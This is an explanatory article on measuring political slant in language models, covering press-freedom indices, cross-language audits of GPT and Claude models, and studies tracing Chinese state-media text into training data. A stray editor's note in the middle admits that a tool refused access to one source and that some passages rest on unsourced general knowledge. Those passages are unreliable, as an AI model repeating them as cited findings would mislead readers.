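# Measuring political slant in language models with the tools of media and censorship research

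## What is political slant, and how has it been measured in the media?

Political slant is a systematic tendency of a source's output to favour one party, government or ideology over another. Researchers in economics, political science and communication have long studied it in newspapers and broadcasting, and have developed several ways to measure it. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people. By 2023 researchers were giving these models political questionnaires, and they have since also applied the methods of media research to them.

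A source can slant the news without stating anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, imagine two newspapers reporting that US unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One, under the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate and the 200,000 additional unemployed, quotes an economist hostile to the administration and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other, under the headline "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of just 0.2 percentage points and quotes an optimistic stock-market strategist. Both stories are factually correct, but the first leaves out the earlier rate and the second leaves out the new one, and readers come away with opposite impressions of the economy.

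*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) defines slant by how reports would shift a reader's beliefs. An outlet gathers facts and follows a reporting strategy, a rule for turning those facts into a report. Strategy σ is to the right of strategy σ′ if a reader who expects σ′ but receives reports written under σ would tend to shift her beliefs to the right. The definition covers distortion, where the report departs from the facts the outlet found, and filtering, where the outlet chooses which facts to pass on. Hiding a story can count as distortion. For example, a newspaper that never invents a scandal still slants to the right if it hides the right's scandals more often than the left's.

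The definition is also purely comparative, so it can place one outlet to the right of another but generally provides no zero point for calling either unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues add that a selection of facts from the middle of the range "has no special normative status", since for some decisions a reader is better served by a source that always picks the facts favouring one side. The same problem applies to scoring a language model as neutral.

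A newspaper's errors and omissions amount to slant only when they lean the same way, because random errors favour no side. Censorship is the exclusion of information because a government requires it, though companies often carry it out. It usually produces slant, but many slanted newspapers have no censor, so a lean in the text does not show that anyone imposed it. In open advocacy, readers know about the slant. In early twentieth-century Denmark, for example, each town had four newspapers, one for each major party, and subscribers knew which way their paper leaned and could discount for it. A reader who mistakes a slanted report for a neutral one has no reason to do so.

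### The system around an outlet

Measuring an outlet's text shows which way it leans but not why. Media scholars therefore also look at who owns the outlet, what the law allows, what officials can do to it and who its readers are. In *Comparing Media Systems*, Hallin and Mancini (2004) did this for eighteen democracies in Western Europe and North America. Their premise is that no journalism is literally neutral, since even reporters who sincerely aim at objectivity absorb political values from how they gather information, how newsrooms recruit and what their society assumes. Media and politics are more closely tied in some countries than in others, and Hallin and Mancini compare countries on four dimensions: the development of a mass-circulation press, the professionalism of journalists, the role of the state, and "political parallelism", or how closely the media mirror the party system.

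To interpret a measure of slant, researchers need to know who controls the outlet, as public broadcasting shows. In France under de Gaulle, the government controlled public broadcasting, formally through the Ministry of Information until 1964. In Italy in the 1980s, the parties divided the three channels of the broadcaster RAI among themselves, while the BBC developed a strong tradition of independence from politicians. A favourable report about a minister might read the same on all three broadcasters, whether it reflected government control, a party's control of its channel or an editor's judgement.

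Hallin and Mancini also distinguish external pluralism, where each outlet leans and the range of outlets provides the balance, from internal pluralism, where each outlet tries to balance its own content. Someone who gets all their political information from a single assistant can rely only on internal pluralism. The comparison with language models is limited, however, because Hallin and Mancini compared only the media systems of established Western democracies and warned against applying their models elsewhere without modification, while much of the research on language models concerns governments that control their press.

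Economists ask a narrower question: who wants the slant? In Mullainathan and Shleifer's account, readers do. A newspaper receives data d, adds slant s and reports n = d + s. Readers hold a belief b and dislike two things, slanting in itself and news that contradicts them. A reader's satisfaction with the paper is

ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P,

where ū is the basic value of reading a paper, P is its price, χ is the weight of the dislike of slanting and φ is the weight of the wish for confirmation. If all readers share the belief b, the slant that pleases them most is s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d). Suppose they expect the economy to grow by 3 percent, the true figure is 1 percent and the two weights are equal. The paper then writes as though growth were 2 percent. Readers who want only information (φ = 0) get none of this slanting.

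Adding a second newspaper does not eliminate slant. If readers share the same views, competition lowers the price, but both papers slant the same way. If readers' views differ, the papers divide the market and move towards the extremes, although a conscientious reader who buys both can work out something close to the truth.

The rival account holds that slant comes from the supply side, meaning owners, journalists or governments. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model a government that suppresses bad news by paying outlets, in cash or favourable regulation, rather than by censoring them. If even one outlet reports the news, voters learn it and that outlet gains the whole audience, worth a. The government must therefore give each of the n outlets the full a to keep it quiet. This costs τa per outlet, where τ measures how hard it is to pass on favours. The government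 can afford to capture the media only if n × τa is below r, the value of holding office. If office is worth 100 million, the audience is worth 10 million and τ is 2, the government can silence four outlets but not six. In this model, unlike the previous one, having more independent outlets protects the public.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested the two accounts on US daily newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), scoring each paper's slant by the phrases it used. Reader preferences accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less. This result favours the demand account, but only for one country with strong legal protection of the press, and it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

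For language models, nobody has yet separated supply-side from demand-side causes of slant. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, suggest a possible supply-side cause, which is that companies have more reason to take care with a model's political output in English than in Spanish or French, because checking it costs money and outside scrutiny happens almost entirely in English. They add that differences between languages could equally come from the training data or the mix of users, and that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their evidence.

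Language models do respond to something like reader demand. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models changed their expressed stance depending on the user's choice of terms, the premises built into the question and the user's stated ideology. But a newspaper prints one edition for everybody, while, as Timoneda (2026) stresses in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, an assistant composes a separate answer for each user, usually in private. Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader could buy the other paper, whereas a user of an assistant does not normally see what it tells anyone else.

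### Four tools

A press-freedom index is a yearly country score for how freely journalists can work. The best known is the World Press Freedom Index of Reporters Without Borders, which draws on expert questionnaires and counts of abuses against journalists. Researchers can use it to estimate how much pressure a newspaper in a given country is likely to be under. They can also use it to test whether a language model writes more favourably about governments that control their press, particularly in those countries' own languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed such a comparison across 37 countries in *State media control influences large language models*.

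Researchers detect censorship by looking for missing content. They compare what an outlet published with what uncensored sources carried, or save online posts before a censor can delete them. In a newspaper, they look for events left out because the state required it. In a language model, they look for refusals, meaning responses in which the model does not do what the user asked, whether it says so or evades the request. They then have to establish whether a government's demand caused the refusal, since a model may also refuse because it is cautious or lacks the relevant information.

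Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue and making them prominent, so that the text encourages a certain reading. The two unemployment stories frame the same statistic in opposite ways. Analysts of framing identify which causes, victims and remedies a news story emphasizes. They can do the same for a model's answer, including one that declines to take sides.

An audit study is an experiment in which a researcher sends an institution requests that differ in one feature and compares the responses. One could test a newspaper's letters page by submitting the same complaint about the government and about the opposition, to see whether the editors print both. To audit a language model, the researcher asks it to criticize one government and then another, in otherwise identical words. The researcher can also vary the person asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which users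 differed only in the political identity they revealed.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A user gives a model text, called the prompt, and the model responds by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Several stages of development determine which tokens it produces, and slant can enter at any of them.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until it is good at predicting the next token. Any political lean in the text is part of what the model learns to predict. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified large samples from six English-language training datasets and found left-leaning documents 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones.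 On eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, the positions in the documents correlated with those of the models at 0.88 on average. This correlation is high, but it rests on only eight points per model. The pretraining collections are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result does not establish cause.

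Governments can also strongly influence the data, especially in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports that state media make up 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data. Developers can counter this influence by leaving some text out, though deciding which text to trust is itself a political judgement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a filter for Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses every view but the state's.

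A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well add "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first show it examples of prompts with good answers. Then, in a common method that Timoneda describes, the model writes between four and nine answers to a prompt, people rank them, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that ranks highly. OpenAI describes post-training as the step meant to "incorporate human choice into the model". Someone has to decide, for example, whether a good answer about abortion takes a position, lists several or declines, and the people ranking the answers apply those rules together with their own judgement. Ceron and colleagues examined two post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of comparisons between better and worse answers. Political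 documents were rarer in both than in the pretraining data but more one-sided. There were about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one among the examples, and about four and a half among the comparisons.

After training, the developer can add system instructions, which are text that the model receives with every prompt and that may tell it how to handle politics. Separate filters can block a question before it reaches the model or alter an answer before the user sees it. A company can change all of this quickly. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a specific political topic. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a given answer, because developers disclose only part of the process.

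The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and as a last step the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model describing a crowd gives "protesters" a probability of 60 percent and "rioters" 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5 they become about 69 and 31 percent, and close to zero the model writes "protesters" practically every time. A researcher who asks only once at temperature 1 may therefore get the less likely word, while one who works near zero will see a mild preference as an absolute one.

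### Reliability and construct validity

Any measure of slant has to meet two standards, reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree, as when someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 70 kilograms each time. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. The scale's reading is a good measure of weight but a poor measure of health, because an athlete and someone who is seriously ill can weigh the same.

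Researchers can improve reliability by repeating a test many times. Ceron and colleagues gave their models each political statement in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version at temperature 1, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. This repetition does not improve construct validity. Even if a model agreed all 2,160 times that childcare should be free, a researcher would need separate evidence to know whether it favours one side when a user asks it to explain a party's childcare policy.

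## Can a press-freedom index predict how a model writes about a government?

A government that controls its press spreads its own account of events in the country's language and suppresses much of the criticism. If language models learn from that text in training, they should write more favourably about the government when prompted in that language. A press-freedom index is a fair test of this prediction only if it tracks government control of the press reasonably well.

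### How the index works

The World Press Freedom Index scores 180 countries from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a freer press. Reporters Without Borders, which publishes the index, defines press freedom as the ability of journalists to choose, produce and distribute news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their safety. The index has one indicator for each part of that definition: political context, legal framework, economic context, sociocultural context and safety.

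A questionnaire supplies fourteen fifteenths of a country's press-freedom score, and a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets supplies the rest. Journalists, researchers, academics and human-rights defenders answer 117 multiple-choice questions about the country, such as how much influence the government has over the editorial boards of the media. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models’ Underestimation of Press Freedom* that the best answer to a question earns 100 points and the worst earns 0, with the others evenly spaced, so five possible answers are worth 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. The overall score is the unweighted average of the index's five indicators.

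A country with 80 for politics, 70 for law, 60 for economics, 75 for society and 90 for safety has an average score of 75. Reporters Without Borders would call its situation "satisfactory", the second of five classes. "Good" starts at 85, "satisfactory" at 70, "problematic" at 55 and "difficult" at 40, and anything lower is "very serious". The classes make maps easy to read, but they put countries at 54 and 56 in different classes while grouping the country at 56 with one at 69.

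The five indicators count equally but contain different numbers of questions, so a question has more influence if its indicator has fewer of them. The political indicator has 33 questions and the safety indicator has only 12. Moving one political answer from worst to best adds about 0.6 points to a country's total. The same change to a safety answer adds about 1.1 points, even though a count of abuses makes up a third of the safety indicator. Someone who thought political control mattered most could defend quite different weights and would get a somewhat different ranking.

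A more basic criticism of expert-coded indices is that different people rate each country, and they may not share a standard. A Norwegian editor might treat a minister's angry phone call as serious interference, while an editor in a country that imprisons reporters might barely remember such a call. Experts may also let a country's general reputation influence their answers to specific questions. Outsiders can't easily check for either problem, because Reporters Without Borders does not disclose the scores for individual questions. Counting abuses avoids some of this subjectivity, but it can understate repression where journalists have already been frightened into silence, because the government then has fewer of them to arrest.

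Loaiza and colleagues tried to validate the index by comparing it with surveys of how many people trust most news most of the time. Even after they removed outliers such as Kenya and Nigeria, where trust is high and press freedom fairly low, the relationship was weak. On average, countries that scored ten points higher on press freedom had only two to three percentage points more people who trusted the news, and the index explained 9 to 14 percent of the variation between countries. This doesn't count much against the index, because people can trust a controlled press, and a free press gives its readers many reasons for distrust.

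A press-freedom index mainly has to put countries in roughly the right order to predict what models write about their governments. It can separate Norway from North Korea whatever standards the individual experts apply when scoring them. It is much less reliable for comparing two countries whose scores are a few points apart.

### One question in two languages

Waight and colleagues used the index in the last of the six studies in their *Nature* paper, after five that concentrate on China. They selected 37 countries for language exclusivity, meaning that at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of the national language lived in the country. This rule excludes Spanish-speaking countries because a model learns Spanish from the media of Spain, Mexico, Argentina and many other places, so no single government could have shaped most of the Spanish training text. A language such as Polish is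 much more closely tied to one country's media.

The rule makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the Arabic-speaking countries and Spanish-speaking Latin America, so the audit provides no direct evidence about Egypt or Venezuela. The rule is also based on the number of speakers rather than the amount of text. Journalists in exile can write a large part of the critical material in a language even when very few of its speakers live abroad, which would weaken the link between a government's control at home and the text a model is trained on.

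The researchers gave the models 4,941 prompts about these countries, or about 134 per country, covering leaders, institutions and the country itself. For example, a prompt might ask whether the Thai parliament represents the public. The model answers once in English and once in Thai, and the researchers translate each answer into the other language. A model judge then compares the two answers, first with both in English and then with both in Thai. The project's companion page, *Cross-National Audit*, explains that the judge picks the answer that reflects more positively on the subject of the question. The order of the answers is random, in case the judge tends to prefer whichever comes first. A country's result is the share of judgements that favour the answer originally written in the national language, averaged over the English and national-language comparisons.

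If the two languages make no difference, that share should be close to 50 percent. Suppose that for one country the national-language answer wins 90 of 134 comparisons, or 67 percent. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.67 × 0.33/134), or about 4 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is roughly twice that, or 8 points, which gives a range of 59 to 75 percent, well above 50.

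This margin is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if the 134 prompts were independent, when many of them are on related topics and involve the same few leaders and institutions. If they carried only as much information as 40 unrelated prompts, the margin would grow to about 15 points and the range would start at 52 percent.

The share also measures how often one answer is more favourable, but not by how much. A Thai answer that drops one critical adjective counts as much as one that denies a coup took place. A model could score 67 percent while severely criticising the government in both languages, or praising it in both. To learn how the model describes the government to users, a researcher has to read the answers or rate each one on an absolute scale.

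### What the models did

The original audit covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3. The lower a country's press-freedom score, the more often answers in its own language were more favourable than answers in English. For countries with high scores, Waight and colleagues found little difference between the languages, and in some cases the national-language answers were slightly less favourable.

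The result for free countries helps to rule out the explanation that people everywhere write more warmly about their own country in their own language, and that models pick up this warmth whether or not a government has interfered. If that were so, the Scandinavian languages should show the same effect. Patriotism could still explain the result if people write more patriotically where the press is less free. That may be true, but it is hard to separate from the effect of controlling the press.

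The four models are now old, and the researchers have rerun the audit on nine newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* presents the results for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, apparently the original 37 and China. As before, the less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favour the people in power. Across the newer models, the researchers put the correlation between press freedom and the favourability of national-language answers at −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. With 38 countries, the 95 percent range is about −0.80 to −0.94, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance.

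The rerun judged answers differently from the original study, in which GPT-4o judged the answers of the OpenAI models and Claude Opus judged those of the Anthropic models. For seven of the newer models, *Cross-National Audit* averages the verdicts of six judges from different developers. This makes the result less dependent on any one judge, although four of the six are also among the models being tested. A single judge rated the other two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Because the judges changed along with the models, comparing the old percentages with the new ones can't show whether models have become more or less slanted.

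The rerun also treats refusals differently. The original study sent them to the judge like any other answer, while the rerun drops a prompt if the model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent of the prompts, so a country with 135 prompts loses three or four. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, which would leave about 90. The missing prompts are unlikely to be a random third, because a model is probably more likely to refuse a question about a president's crimes than one about a ministry's duties. The score for DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore covers only the prompts it answered in both languages. The software finds refusals by searching for typical Chinese and English phrases, so it could miss a refusal in Thai unless it searches the translation.

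### From correlation to cause

The 4,941 prompts cover 37 countries, and press freedom varies only between countries, so the prompts provide at most 37 independent tests of the theory. Another thousand questions about Thailand would make the estimate for Thailand more precise but add no evidence about whether press freedom matters. With 37 independent cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. An analyst who counted every prompt as independent would accept one of 0.03. The analysis therefore has to treat the country as the unit, for example by clustering standard errors by country, which allows for correlated errors among answers about the same country. The number of independent cases may be lower than 37, because neighbouring countries often share a history, a style of government and a good deal of news.

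The observed correlation holds after this correction, but the correction cannot separate press freedom from everything that accompanies it. Countries with a free press tend to be richer, and people in rich countries have put more text online. Danish has a large and well-edited web for its number of speakers, while Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, has a much smaller one. A model that is weak in a language may produce bland, textbook-like statements, and a judge could rate a bland description of a harsh government as more favourable. Translation might add to the effect by losing irony or softening an accusation.

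Scarcity of text can also be part of the mechanism that Waight and colleagues propose. If few independent outlets publish in a language, official material makes up more of a model's training text. Statistically controlling for text volume might therefore remove some of the state's influence too. It would be better to measure the share of available text that comes from each country's government and see whether that predicts the model's answers more closely than total volume does.

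The audit compares two answers, so a high share could mean that the national-language answer is flattering or that the English one is unusually harsh. Foreign correspondents and human-rights organisations write extensively in English about repressive governments, and the experts behind the index may well read the same reports. A government with a bad international reputation could then receive a low index score and harsh English answers for the same reason, and the two would correlate even if the government's own media had no influence on the model.

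Waight and colleagues ran further checks to test such explanations. They compared answers against Spanish and then Chinese instead of English. If the pattern came only from harsh English answers, it should disappear in these comparisons. They also ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where the supposed cause is absent, by asking about a different country in the same pair of languages. The Thai government, for example, has far more control over what Thai media report about Thailand than over the general tone of the language, so Thai answers that were warmer about every country would point to the language, or to the model's weak command of it. Finally, they replaced the index with other measures of media freedom, in case the result depended on the peculiarities of one organisation's questionnaire.

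None of these three checks holds national wealth constant, and Waight and colleagues call the cross-national result correlational. They rely on their studies of China for evidence about the mechanism. The index does predict which way a model's answers will differ between languages, so it can help researchers decide which languages to examine first, even if wealth or scarce text explains part of the correlation.

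### The index as an answer key

A researcher can also treat the index as the correct answer and measure how closely a model agrees with it. Loaiza and colleagues did this in early 2025 with six models: GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the United States, DeepSeek and Qwen from China, Mistral from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. They took the index's own questionnaire and added a country to each question, as in "In Cameroon, is the broadcast licensing process transparent?" The model had to reply with a single letter. Each model answered 117 questions about each of 180 countries, or 21,060 in total. The researchers scored the answers by the index's rules but left out the count of abuses.

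All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did. The share of countries that a model scored below the index ranged from 71 percent for DeepSeek to 97 percent for ChatGPT, although the paper's abstract gives 93 percent as the highest figure. The average shortfall ranged from 5.6 points for DeepSeek to 16.8 for ChatGPT.

The shortfall was larger for freer countries. To show this, Loaiza and colleagues fitted a line for each model,

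model's score − index score = α + β × index score,

and left out the countries where the developers are based. If β is zero, the model is equally harsh on everyone. A negative β means that it becomes harsher as the press becomes freer. For ChatGPT, α is −6.0 and β is −0.19. A country with 30 points on the index would therefore get about 18 from ChatGPT, a shortfall of 12, and a country with 90 points would get about 67, a shortfall of 23. The same calculation for all six models gives these ratings:

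| Model | Countries rated below the index | Expected rating at 30 on the index | Expected rating at 90 on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | 18 | 67 |
| Gemini | 96% | 22 | 62 |
| Qwen | 93% | 24 | 62 |
| Falcon | 89% | 31 | 50 |
| Mistral | 87% | 27 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | 29 | 79 |

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the cause is how much criticism gets published. Journalists in a free country can report on threats to their freedom, so the data used to train a model contains many such reports. A repressive government suppresses them. This explanation fits well with the cross-national audit, where governments with more control over the media are also portrayed more favorably than they otherwise might be.

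But a model that answered badly would produce part of the same pattern, even without any bias in its training data. Random answers earn an average of 50 points for every country, which is 20 too many for a country at 30 and 40 too few for one at 90. Abstaining can also move a rating towards the middle of the scale. In the question about Cameroon, for example, the middle option is "No opinion", which counts as 50 points. Random or evasive answers can't explain the whole pattern, since they would make ratings too high for countries below 50, and most of the models rated those countries too low as well. However, Falcon's ratings vary so little between countries that its low score for free countries is weak evidence of a particular bias against them.

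Five of the six models rated their developer's home country more favourably than their ratings of other countries would suggest. The clearest case is DeepSeek, which rated China nearly 20 points above its index score. For other countries that low on the index, DeepSeek's ratings were on average within about a point of the experts'. Gemini and ChatGPT favoured the United States by smaller amounts, and Mistral showed no consistent favour towards France. Each model has only one home country, though, so a single odd set of answers can produce a home bias. The researchers repeated the questionnaire for 22 countries with the answer options in random order, and DeepSeek still favoured China. They did not systematically vary the wording of the questions.

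The index must meet a much stricter standard as an answer key than as a predictor. If the experts had scored every country six points too generously, correcting the error would not change the correlation in the cross-national audit, because the order of the countries and the distances between them would stay the same. But it would eliminate DeepSeek's average shortfall of 5.6 points. Agreement with the index is also ambiguous, because Reporters Without Borders publishes its rankings, and a model trained on them could reproduce a country's reputation without having learned anything else about its press.

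---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not draw on page S1. The researcher's note says the tool refused the Nature paper as "not to be used", under any address, and left the decision to you, and I saw no decision. The section therefore lacks the breakdown of study 6 by press-freedom class and model, and the outcomes of the placebo, baseline-language, alternative-measure and clustered-error checks. I can add these if you clear S1. The class thresholds and the criticisms of expert-coded indices rest on general knowledge, because no other page covered them.*

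## Can slant be traced to state media in the training data?

If press control affects language models through their training data, official text should appear in that data, and training a model on it should make its answers more favourable to the government. Waight and colleagues tested both predictions for China in the first five studies of their *Nature* paper. They chose China because its government controls the media tightly, the country publishes an enormous amount online, and researchers could already recognise text the government had written.

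### An earlier test on two encyclopedias

Two of the team, Yang and Roberts, had tried the idea on a much simpler technology. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked entirely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a similar encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu reviews every edit before it appears and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive pages. Baidu Baike also had 16 times as many entries as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive as training data.

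Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words occurring in similar surroundings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how closely the words are associated. To score a word, they subtracted its average cosine with negative words from its average cosine with positive words. If "democracy" averages 0.3 with words like "stability" and 0.2 with words like "chaos", it scores 0.1. They then compared the scores from the two encyclopedias.

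On a vocabulary typical of Chinese propaganda, words for freedom scored 0.62 standard deviations lower in Baidu Baike, and words for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. With a general dictionary of positive and negative words, the Party still scored higher, but the difference for freedom disappeared. Dissidents even scored somewhat higher in Baidu Baike with that dictionary, perhaps because the encyclopedia contains so little about them.

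Yang and Roberts also trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same examples but embeddings from either Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. The best pair were almost equally accurate, at 83 percent with Baidu Baike and 82 percent with Wikipedia, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed that they differed on political subjects. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that people in Hong Kong could have the democracy that Taiwan has. A program using Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled it negative, and its Wikipedia counterpart labelled it positive.

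Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also have different contributors and readers. To isolate that effect, a researcher has to identify the state's text and control how much of it a model is trained on.

### Finding copied text

Newspapers that work independently rarely print the same paragraph on the same day. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, used such matches and leaked propaganda directives to find scripted articles, which are government texts that newspapers had to reprint with light changes. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of that work by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that scripted propaganda on front pages rose from 7 to 20 percent between 2012 and 2021.

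For the *Nature* paper, the researchers combined 530,694 scripted articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call this collection state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government has scripted or selected for publication. In study 1, run in March and April 2024, they searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from a cleaned archive of web pages. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents.

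To detect copying, they broke every document into overlapping sequences of five words. "The meeting stressed the need to uphold stability" has eight words and so four sequences, the first running from "The" to "need" and the last from "the" to "stability". If each sequence occurs only once, the cosine similarity of two documents is

shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

Changing "stability" to "unity" alters only the last sequence, so the similarity is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. Changing "need" to "duty" alters all four, so the similarity falls to zero, although the meaning is much the same. The measure therefore finds copied wording but misses paraphrase.

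Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if they scored 0.2 or above. A news article with 100 sequences and a web page with 400 would reach that threshold if they shared 40, since 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. The threshold is low because a web page usually includes menus, advertisements and other articles. To check it, two research assistants read pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, either between the two documents or from a third text, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

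Overall, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents matched, or about 3.1 million. Among documents naming political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The same kind of search for text from Chinese Wikipedia matched only 0.13 percent.

Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked official websites would still collect most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matches are partial, and many probably reflect stock official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, so 1.64 percent isn't the share of documents that are government articles. A page could also match because it quotes an official statement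 to criticise it.

Study 1 shows that wording from state media is common in an open dataset of the kind developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they train on, so the researchers needed another way to find out whether commercial models had seen the same text.

### Completing a phrase from memory

Models sometimes reproduce text that occurs often in their training data. In study 2, run in January 2025, Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 typical of the rest. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase, with the temperature set to zero, and compared its continuation with the real one.

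The comparison used edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Text with a distance below 0.4 counted as memorised. Some outputs matched exactly, such as a slogan urging people to enhance the "Four Consciousnesses" and strengthen the "Four Confidences". Looser matches also counted. One official phrase describes countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model wrote that they wanted to develop while keeping their own culture, which scored 0.37. Under a stricter limit of 0.2, memorisation rates fell by about half.

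The models were GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 (the January 2024 preview), GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to expect their chatbot to "parrot propaganda". Study 2 can't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to have memorised and supplied half of each.

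A model might also complete a phrase because there is only one natural way to finish it. The researchers checked this by looking up each phrase's opening words in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one ending for 44 percent of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6 percent of the state phrases, so the state phrases seem to have been harder to guess. Many of the ordinary phrases were legal boilerplate, such as notices that a website doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. *Train Once, Answer All (2025)* describes the same tendency in a small English-language model, which had memorised many software licences.

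A model can learn a slogan from almost any source, so Waight and colleagues also tested the models on three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. Between them, the five models nearly reproduced the endings of 37 passages. Claude 3 Opus completed one of these without error, a passage on the loyalty that legal officials owe to the party, the state, the people and the law.

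Not all 37 passages are good evidence of memorization. In one about a rocket launch, the half that the model received already contained most of the sentence it had to supply. Four of the five models completed another passage, Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire. But they could have done this by learning the formula for such messages, because Xi's message to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion uses almost the same words.

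Another problem with completion tests is that a model can sometimes complete a text that wasn't in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed from a training dataset every text that a model had completed, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete many of the removed texts, often because near-copies or short overlapping fragments remained. Study 2 therefore can't prove that a particular government article was in the training data. This matters less for the researchers' broader argument, since near-copies of state text would also carry the state's wording. Study 2 is strong evidence that the models learned this wording somewhere, but it doesn't show whether the wording changed their answers to political questions.

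### Training a model on scripted news

The best way to measure that effect would be to train a large commercial model twice, with and without the state's text. This is far too expensive for academic researchers, so in study 3 Waight and colleagues continued the training of a small open model, Llama 2 13b, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on a different collection of Chinese text:

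- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- a random sample of CulturaX, matched by length, from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media.

Each version received 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained every copy on the same set of mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. They did the pretraining between March and September 2024. In January 2025 they asked each copy and the original model, whose only additional training was on the instructions, 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge which answer was more favourable to China.

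After training on just 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. This is far above the 50 percent expected if training had no effect, since the margin of error with 144 questions is about 7 percentage points. Unscripted state news and ordinary web text had smaller effects.

The answers to individual questions were less orderly. Waight and colleagues give these examples from the original model and from each version after all 64,000 examples:

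| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, in a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but many rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The answers to the first question become more favourable from top to bottom. On the second question, the model trained on web text gives a more positive answer than the one trained on unscripted state news, and it gets the party system wrong. The average over 144 questions is much better evidence than any single answer.

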